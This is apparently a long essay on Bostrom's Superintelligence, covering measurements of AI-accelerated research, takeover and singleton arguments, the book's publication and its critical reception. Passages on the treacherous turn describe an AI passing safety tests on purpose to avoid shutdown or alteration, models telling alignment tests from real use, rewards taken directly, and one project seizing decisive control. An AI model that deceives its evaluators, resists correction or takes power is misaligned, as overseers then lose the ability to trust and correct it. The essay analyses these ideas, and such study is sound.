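By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for people to try to measure the effect. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the developer Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily judge the result because, according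 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.)

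1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Computing power hasn't been growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of labour. Labour must therefore have increased by a factor of four to nine.
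3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough guess is a factor of ten.

The last step uses the same fact as Thorstad's fishing argument, but Cotra takes it to mean that AI must already be helping a great deal. The estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say informally, that they work about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. Such reports are unreliable, though. In July, METR (2026) listed two earlier self-reported estimates, of about four times and about twice, and noted that both came with strong cautions in the original reports. Anthropic's contributors also merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, which is a less subjective measure. In a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

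A second set of measurements comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "pretraining loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

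AI may not have caused this striking change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That flat stretch makes whatever follows look steep. Toby Ord, who commented on Bostrom's 2012 paper, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

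Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. It leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Two such indices also don't show the sudden change that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that this mismatch may be related to how well different models use longer outputs, according to a Swedish news report (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

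Anthropic's acceleration has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun training models to reason at length, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and likewise attributed it to reasoning models. METR's researchers agree that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, but think AI is now the main one, for reasons that Anthropic redacted.

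Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, we couldn't tell from this which row of the growth table applies. AI assistance adds optimisation power, so progress should speed up at first whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. We would need to see whether the pace keeps increasing as systems improve, and a single doubling is too little evidence. The steady progress that nostalgebraist sees before and after each company's jump looks more like a step than runaway growth, although the data are sparse.

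Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if computing power stopped growing. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes this more likely, but that it "could still go either way". The evidence counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra researchers barely help unless computing power also grows faster, but not against the milder view that a shortage of computing power would eventually cap progress at several times today's pace.

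In another article, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson notes that some new algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so some apparent software progress may depend on having more computers. He guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is easier to meet now than when Bostrom could cite only Moore's law, but nobody has met it yet. The measurements also count somewhat against the fastest takeoffs, in which superintelligence arrives within days, because AI has been helping to improve AI for many months and the pace of improvement seems to have only roughly doubled.

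### Whether one project could take over

A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. It could then form a singleton. Whether any project gains this advantage depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is and how fast the takeoff goes.

Suppose two projects both follow the explosive path in the growth table, and one is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, behind the other. The follower's intelligence is 5 when the leader's reaches 10, and just under 10 when the leader's reaches 1,000. On the exponential path, a project five weeks ahead would always be only about 10% more intelligent. A short lead is therefore decisive only if growth is faster than exponential, or if a small advantage in intelligence is enough to win.

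Bostrom compares the development of superintelligence with earlier technology races. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, about four years before the Soviet Union did. In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, a project with a lead of even a few months would finish before the second began. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

The atomic bomb also shows that a country can have a monopoly on a powerful weapon without conquering the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to use such an advantage. Governments hold back partly because they fear the risks, can't agree among themselves or have moral objections. A machine with a single open-ended goal might have none of these reasons to hold back.

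Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a single winner in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thought AI progress would come from many small innovations, which different groups would make and then sell to or copy from one another. A project could get ahead, but it would still depend on everyone else's work, so it couldn't outgrow the rest of the world. The recent record fits this fairly well. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI pulled ahead of its rivals after its acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic overtook it after its own acceleration.

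That doesn't rule out a decisive lead later. If AI does most of the research, a company could keep its best model and ideas to itself, and the gap between companies could widen quickly. But the argument then depends on a fast takeoff. Thorstad points out that people who drop the intelligence explosion from the argument need another reason to think a machine could form a singleton, and a detailed account of how a less powerful machine could destroy humanity.

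Bostrom devotes a chapter to how a world with several superintelligences could still be dangerous for people. Machines could do almost any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, so people who owned nothing would be unable to earn enough to live on, even if no machine tried to harm them. People would have more time to respond to this danger than to a takeover.

### The treacherous turn

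Bostrom argues that testing a machine before giving it any power may not reveal bad goals, because a machine with such goals would pass the tests on purpose if it understood that its makers would otherwise switch it off or alter it. This argument extends the 2012 paper's warning about cooperation that might not last.

Bostrom tells a story about how sensible people could wrongly come to trust a dangerous AI. Early driverless cars crash, and smarter ones crash less. The same happens with other machines, and over the years people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Their evidence is plentiful and true, but it comes from machines too weak to gain by deceiving anyone, and the rule fails when a machine is clever enough to plan a takeover.

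How worrying this is depends on how well such a machine could hide. As an invented example, suppose people think a machine is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and that a treacherous one has a 20% chance of giving itself away in any test. If the machine passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is treacherous falls from 50% to about 10%. But if a treacherous machine can always recognise a test and behave well, the probability stays at 50% however many tests it passes.

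At first, a machine would probably not be so good at hiding bad goals. It would have to form them, realise that it should conceal them and learn to do so well, without its makers catching an earlier, clumsier attempt. They will have many chances to catch one if the takeoff lasts years, but might have none if it is sudden.

The philosopher John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, objected in 2015 that this way of arguing makes evidence useless, because if good behaviour could always be a trick, no amount of it can reassure anyone. He compared Bostrom to theologians who say that God may allow evil for reasons we can't see. Danaher didn't think this refuted Bostrom, because it could equally be a reason to worry more. But the objection is too strong if behaviour isn't the only evidence. People can also look at how a machine was trained and what happens inside it, which could be harder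 for it to fake.

Recent models already have one of the abilities that a treacherous turn requires. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. Good behaviour in these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The ability isn't evidence of treachery, though, because a model can have it without any hidden plan.

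### Goals that go wrong

Bostrom describes three ways in which a superintelligence could pursue a harmless-sounding goal and cause a disaster:

- **Perverse instantiation.** The machine achieves the stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. Told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to touch the muscles of the face, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.
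- **Infrastructure profusion.** The machine turns everything it can reach into equipment for pursuing its goal, as in Bostrom's earlier examples of the giant calculator and the paperclip factories.
- **Mind crime.** The machine simulates people in such detail that the simulations are conscious, perhaps to predict how real people will behave, and then mistreats or deletes them.

Mind crime is the most original of these, because the victims would be inside the machine, where they might go unnoticed. It is possible only if a simulation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute.

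Bostrom accepts that the superintelligence in the example of the smiles might know that people didn't mean this. The knowledge wouldn't change what it did, because its goal is to make people smile, not to do what its makers had in mind. It would make a difference only if the makers had already given the machine the goal of doing what they mean.

Loading values into a machine is difficult because a program has to define them in terms of simpler operations. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness can't just type the word "happiness", and philosophers have argued for centuries about what such words mean without reaching a definition precise enough to use. The programmers could wait until the machine was clever enough to understand the word without a definition, but by then it might be able to resist having its goals changed.

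Bostrom considers several ways around this and finds problems with all of them. A machine rewarded for good behaviour could take the reward directly, a problem he described to the Extropians list in 1997. He is more hopeful about having the machine learn its values. Someone might write down a set of values, seal them in an envelope and give a machine the goal of realising whatever the envelope describes. The machine can't look inside, but it can guess the contents from what it knows about the writer, and improve its guesses as it learns more. Its goal stays the same, so it has no reason to resist learning. The difficulty is to specify, in a way a program can use, what the machine should be guessing.

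People would also have to decide which values to give the machine. Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2003. The proposal avoids making today's moral mistakes permanent, but it assumes that people's wishes would agree well enough to give the machine clear instructions.

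### Whether AI trained on human text fits the picture

Most of the book is about a machine that has a final goal and chooses whatever actions would best achieve it. Eric Drexler challenged this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report published by Bostrom's own institute. Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including improving AI, without any single agent trying to rule the world. The main weakness of this reply is that many customers want an agent, because directing every step of a task is tiresome. Developers already sell systems that can work on a long task without supervision.

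Today's leading systems also get their intelligence in a way Bostrom doesn't foresee in the book. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on an enormous amount of data. Learning to predict human writing gives a system a great deal of knowledge about what people mean and value before it has anything much like a final goal.

Language models have made the problem of loading values easier in one respect. Bostrom feared that a machine would be too simple to understand human values until it was too powerful to correct. Language models understood ordinary moral language well while they were still weak enough to retrain, so developers can use words like "honest" and "harmless" without first defining them in code. The crudest perverse instantiations, such as a machine told to make people smile that paralyses their faces into smiles, therefore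 look less likely than they did in 2014.

But a system can understand values without having them, as Bostrom said about the machine that makes people smile. Kaplan says models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless in the reinforcement stage, where they also learn to solve problems and write code. This stage resembles the reward training Bostrom distrusted, since a system gets better at whatever earns a high score, which may not be exactly what its developers want. Lorica attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement training. The more of a system's ability comes from pursuing rewards, the closer it may be to the goal-seeking machine in the book.

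Some developers are now considering limits on pretraining loss to slow AI down until they can monitor it better. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which could push them towards the type of training that best fits Bostrom's argument.

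## How Oxford University Press published the book and how it was received

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. The press is a department of the university where Bostrom worked. Outside specialists and a committee of academics judge the books it considers, but nobody has made their assessments of this one public.

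### How the press approves a book

Oxford University Press describes the usual steps:

1. The author submits a proposal, with any chapters that are ready.
2. An editor who likes the proposal sends it to outside specialists. They know who the author is, but the author doesn't learn who they are.
3. The author replies in writing to their criticisms and explains what will change.
4. Staff discuss the proposal and the reports at an internal meeting.
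5. A committee of senior academics, the Delegates, decides whether to publish.

Oxford University Press normally gets at least two reports on an academic book, according to its peer-review statement. Both must be positive for the project to continue, judging by *Publishing Your Book*, a Women's Classical Caucus guide that draws on advice from an Oxford editor.

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University Press*, the university appoints the Delegates from its own academic staff, and they meet every two weeks in term. The press now says that some of them work at other leading institutions. Louise Richardson, who chaired the Delegates when she was Oxford's vice-chancellor, wrote in *Foreword by the Vice-Chancellor* (2022) that Delegates sometimes argue for publishing a book "with whose arguments they strongly disagree". So their approval of *Superintelligence* wouldn't show that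 they believed its conclusions.

The press avoids outside readers from the author's own faculty, but academics at Bostrom's university probably made the final decision. The readers may have judged a plan and some chapters rather than the finished book. This is based on the press's current rules, which may have been different when it accepted *Superintelligence*.

### What is known about this book

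No readers' reports on *Superintelligence* are public. Bostrom thanks his editor, Keith Mansfield, for especially detailed comments, but he doesn't mention anonymous referees, though he did in his 2002 and 2012 papers. That is weak evidence that the book had none, since authors don't always thank a publisher's readers.

The book changed quite late. An early catalogue entry from the press lists 13 chapters, but the finished book has 15. A chapter called "Singularity Dynamics" became "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", and Bostrom says in the book that he avoids the word "singularity" because of its confused and "techno-utopian" associations. The early list also has no chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" or "Multipolar scenarios". It is impossible to tell whether readers' reports led to these changes.

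It is also unclear whether the press put the book on its academic list or its trade list, which is for general readers. The book has 260 pages of main text and 64 of notes and bibliography, a lot for a popular book. Wikipedia classes it as both philosophy and popular science. The choice of list could affect whether the Delegates had to approve the book, because the press says they approve each "academic or professional title", which might not include trade books. But according to the press's American catalogue, they vet all its publications.

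Oxford University Press had already published a book on the subject, Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1999), and two books that Bostrom co-edited: *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and *Human Enhancement* (2009). Human extinction was not yet an established academic topic when Bostrom's institute began publishing on it, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The 2008 book was therefore probably a bigger risk for the press than *Superintelligence* was.

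*Superintelligence* began that year as one chapter of a book about existential risk. Sandberg says the chapter got "out of hand", and Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom eventually pasted it into a new file. Bostrom's institute gave an early manuscript to people attending its January 2011 conference on AI, and a study group discussed later drafts. The book therefore had many critical readers before publication, but most of them probably already thought the subject was important.

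### The people Bostrom thanks

Bostrom names 76 people in the acknowledgements and thanks 60 of them for "extensive discussions". He doesn't give their affiliations, so any count by place is approximate.

At least 16 of the 60 worked or studied at Oxford while Bostrom was writing the book, about half of them at his own institute. The others include the philosopher Derek Parfit, the physicist David Deutsch and Bill Roscoe, who ran the computer science department.

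About five of the 60 worked for the Singularity Institute at some point, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. At least five more, including Elon Musk, were in California for other reasons. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Paul Christiano were at Berkeley, Moshe Looks was at Google, and Peter Eckersley worked for a digital-rights group in San Francisco.

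The Singularity Institute had a slightly larger part in the book than these numbers show. Bostrom thanks 11 people for especially detailed comments, and two of them, Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, had worked there. At least two of the people who helped him prepare the manuscript were also on its staff.

Most of the rest were neither at Oxford nor in California. They include the philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and several AI researchers. Two of the researchers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014. Bostrom also thanks people who doubted much of his case, such as Robin Hanson. He had thanked five people in 1998, and only Hanson and Sandberg appear again in this much broader list.

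### Bostrom on his debts and his mistakes

Bostrom says he has tried to be "somewhat diligent" with his citations, but that the influences on him "are too many to fully document". He finally credits I. J. Good in the first chapter, where he quotes Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and says Good might have been the first to set out the essentials. The quotation includes the condition that the machine be docile, which Bostrom left out in 2005.

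An endnote names others who worried early about the danger. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Good himself called in 1970 for an association to deal with the risks. The note makes the idea look older and more academic than Bostrom's earlier reference lists did. Bostrom remarks, in a discussion of computer hardware, that the book might not have been written without the internet. That is probably true, since he first tried out several of its ideas on a mailing list.

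Bostrom writes in the preface that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He thinks he has probably missed some considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. But he says the alternative views are substantially worse, especially the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.

This last claim is much easier to defend than the book's full argument. If Bostrom is wrong about how fast machines would improve, for example, studying how to control them could still be sensible. But if his conclusions are as uncertain as he says, they are a weak basis for any very costly policy.

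### What the reviewers said

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who was trying to build machines with general intelligence, had organised a conference with Bostrom at Oxford in 2012. His review of the book, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Bostrom had co-founded. Goertzel (2015) says that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's "Big Ideas". He thinks Bostrom's main contribution was to present them with the care of a first-rate analytic philosopher, though he admits that this is an oversimplification.

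Goertzel is right that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views were very close by 2014, but the mailing-list archives don't support giving Yudkowsky all the credit. When the two corresponded in December 1998, Bostrom worried about safety while Yudkowsky wanted to press ahead. Goertzel also remembers Yudkowsky as more excited than frightened then. Some of the other ideas came from Good and Steve Omohundro.

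Goertzel's second criticism is better. He says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a catastrophe is possible, then often write as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thinks they treat the dangers of one type of AI, which maximises a reward, as dangers of AI in general. He prefers to think of intelligence as something that organises itself and keeps changing as its surroundings change, and believes the danger then looks much smaller. That follows only if people build AI of this kind, and a machine whose goals keep changing might not be safe either.

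John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher, reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014, under the title *What Your Computer Can't Know*. He argued that computers only manipulate symbols and have no consciousness, beliefs or desires, so they can't want to harm anyone. He concluded that there was no real danger of them rising up and killing us.

Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. In an endnote, he says he thinks a machine could have real thoughts about the world, which Searle denies, but that his argument doesn't depend on it. He seems to be right about that, since a heat-seeking missile can destroy a plane without wanting anything. Searle would need to show that a machine without desires couldn't plan well enough to be dangerous, which is a claim about what machines can do rather than whether they have minds.

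Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised more practical objections in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015), a review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. He also thought that Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine acceptable values. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead, having the machine learn about them by reading, and telling it to do nothing that they would have seriously disapproved of.

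Davis's rule would forbid turning everyone into paperclips. It also seems more practical now than it did in 2015, because language models already contain a great deal of information about what famous people thought. But Bostrom could reply that the hard part is getting the machine to adopt the rule as a goal, and Davis's suggestion doesn't help much with that.

In the journal *Philosophy*, Sheldon Richmond judged the book more realistic than Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. That is fairly weak praise, because Kurzweil predicted that people and machines would merge by 2045.

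Many AI researchers were dismissive. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and one of the field's pioneers, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists others who took the danger seriously, including David McAllester, who had led a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2009. In January 2015 many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The book may have encouraged them, but AI's surprisingly fast progress since 2010 probably mattered more.

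Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, later surveyed people who doubt AI risk and compared them with people sceptical of other areas of science. He also suggested ways to reduce this scepticism among AI researchers. Bostrom thanks Yampolskiy in the book. The comparison seems unfair to critics like Davis, who had answered Bostrom's arguments in detail.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

The best-known attempt to show that experts disagreed with Bostrom came from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent his survey to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and distinguished work. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

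| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that most experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

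The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, so the answers couldn't show whether anyone thought it was dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, although he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. Bostrom also expected human-level AI to come later than most of the experts he had polled expected.

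Their reply is convincing on this point. Bostrom says in the preface that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being close, so a late date doesn't refute it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already answered other critics the same way, saying that making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research, so people should start well before the machines are close.

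The 20 fellows who answered "never" are a bigger problem for Bostrom, because they rejected the first step of his argument. Dafoe and Russell say little about them beyond suggesting that the headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That also overstates the result, since someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell also say that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked experts about the danger. In his survey with Vincent Müller, more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But the endnotes to *Superintelligence* show that only 29 of the 100 researchers in this group replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. On average, those 29 gave a 7.6% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, compared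 with 17.2% for all the survey's respondents.

Neither Dafoe nor Russell was entirely independent of Bostrom. Bostrom thanks Russell in the book, and Dafoe later worked at Bostrom's institute. Etzioni apologised in his response for quoting the comparison with Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology too. Etzioni did not withdraw his conclusion but agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

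### A bestseller among technology executives

Bostrom doesn't seem to have expected many readers. He says in the preface that he wrote for "an earlier time-slice of myself" and that this could prove "a narrow demographic". He also says he tried to make the book easy to read but doesn't think he quite succeeded. Even so, the book ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014.

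Early that month, before the official American publication date, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015, during a talk in China, and said he couldn't understand how people failed to see what a huge challenge AI was. Khatchadourian reports that the philosophers Singer and Parfit also considered the book important, but their opinions got much less attention than those of Musk and Gates. In November 2015, Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had "the status of a sage" among Silicon Valley's elite.

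Musk already knew Bostrom, who had thanked him in the book for discussions. In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and $1.5 million of this went towards a new centre that Bostrom led. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* quotes Bostrom as saying that people like Musk and Stephen Hawking were "valuable mainly because they draw attention to the issues" and could bring in money. For the research, he wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and "maybe some philosophy".

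## How far the record supports calling these Silicon Valley arguments

By the time Musk and Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had worked on its arguments for about seventeen years, at universities in London, New Haven and Oxford. His five main publications on the subject compare as follows:

| Publication | Where Bostrom worked | Publisher | Evidence of refereeing | Main sources on superintelligence |
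|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) | London School of Economics | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, publisher unknown | None | Moravec, neuroscientists |
| *Existential Risks* (2002) | Yale | World Transhumanist Association | Bostrom thanks anonymous referees, but he had co-founded the journal | Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Hanson, Yudkowsky |
| *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) | Oxford | An institute that printed its own conference's papers | None | Drexler, Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Hanson, Yudkowsky |
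| *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | Oxford | Springer | Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, but a colleague had invited the paper | Omohundro, Singularity Institute writers, academic philosophers |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Oxford | Oxford University Press | The press normally uses outside readers, but their reports are private | Good, Yudkowsky, AI researchers, philosophers |

Peer review became stricter, though unevenly. The 2003 conference paper may have had less scrutiny than the 2002 article, and nobody outside the press knows how closely its reviewers examined the book. In 2002 Bostrom cited many academic philosophers, but not on superintelligence, and by 2012 he was citing a few on what a superintelligence would want. Only the last of the five publishers was in Oxford, and nothing suggests that any of the other four was in Silicon Valley.

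Referees didn't check every part of the argument equally well, however. The three who read the 2012 paper were judging claims about a superintelligence's goals. But the danger also depends heavily on Bostrom's claims that a superintelligence could follow human-level AI within days and that the first one could take over the world. Those claims appeared together in the 2003 conference volume and then in the book. As far as anyone can tell, no referee for an established journal examined his case for them before 2014.

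Bostrom published a short article on one of these ideas, *What Is a Singleton?*, in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006. The journal also reprinted his 1998 forecast that year.

### The 2006 reprints

The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted the 2003 paper, also in 2006. That journal and *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* later belonged to Addleton Academic Publishers, whose online shop still has a page for each reprint. It is unclear who edited either journal in 2006. According to the Finnish library catalogue Finna, *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* began in 2002. Its entry lists publishers' addresses in Bucharest and Woodside, New York, and marks the journal as peer-reviewed, but catalogues usually take such labels from the publisher.

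Żuradzki and Wroński (2024) call both journals fake in *How a widely used ranking system ended up with three fake journals*. They found articles that followed a single template, authors from institutes that don't seem to exist and an editorial board with ten dead members. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* nonetheless ranked third out of 806 philosophy journals in a widely used citation table, and the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* ranked fifth. They ranked so high partly because they exchanged citations with Addleton's other journals, which supplied 208 of the 541 citations behind the first journal's score.

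This evidence is about the journals in the 2020s. A reader who commented on Żuradzki and Wroński's article compared the old tables of contents and thought that *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* had been fairly normal until 2020. That is only one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the journal was a sham when Bostrom published there. Addleton announced in 2024 that an Indian company would take over both journals, but CEEOL, a database of journals from Central and Eastern Europe, lists issues of *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* up to 2023 and marks it as no longer published.

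The reprints don't add much to the papers' academic record, because an editor has less reason to send an already published paper to referees. On Addleton's page for the forecast, Bostrom's abstract still predicts superhuman AI in the first third of "the next century", which by 2006 would have meant the 2100s. The page for the other paper gives Bostrom an Oxford address, so anyone who found the forecast on Addleton's site could easily think he had written it at Oxford.

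### Where critics say the ideas came from

The most influential critical account is by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who published it in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, introduces their paper. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, grew out of seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL:

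- **Transhumanism** and **Extropianism**, the movements Bostrom belonged to in the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world and that people should help it along.
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, the movement that formed around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong.
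- **Effective Altruism**, which tries to calculate how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. According to Globaia's digest of their paper, they describe Bostrom as an active Extropian, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association and the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They place the birth of longtermism in Oxford. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres calls Bostrom an Oxford philosopher who took part in the Extropian movement.

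Gebru and Torres don't claim that Silicon Valley invented these arguments. *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley only from about 2015. By that account, the ideas caught on there more than twenty years after the movement began, and just after Bostrom's book came out.

Torres used to be a transhumanist and wrote about AI alongside some of the movement's best-known members in the early 2010s, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The article also reports two objections to the TESCREAL account. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls it "highly polemical" and says it ignores parts of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to grouping the investor Marc Andreessen with people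 who fear that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Torres calls such disagreements family disputes.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also asks whether the label is informative. It is informative about Bostrom's own background, because he helped found one of these movements and took part in another. It is less useful for working out who agreed with him, since Ben Goertzel, whom Gebru and Torres treat as the leading cosmist, wrote one of the more critical reviews of *Superintelligence*.

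The link to eugenics is also weaker for this argument than for some of Bostrom's other work. Gebru and Torres point out that his 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children, among the existential risks, although Bostrom thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before it mattered. But his argument about superintelligence doesn't rely on that entry, and the 2012 paper defines intelligence as skill at planning and prediction, not as what an IQ test measures.

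The science journalist Adam Becker blames the Valley more directly. The subtitle of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) refers to "Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity", and Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, describes the book as being about the unscientific ideas that drive the industry's leaders. But people can promote ideas they did not originate. Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths* summarises Becker as tracing the worldview to "fringe online subcultures" and misunderstood philosophy, with billionaires promoting it later. Farrell (2025) notes in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, that the book opens with Yudkowsky, not an executive.

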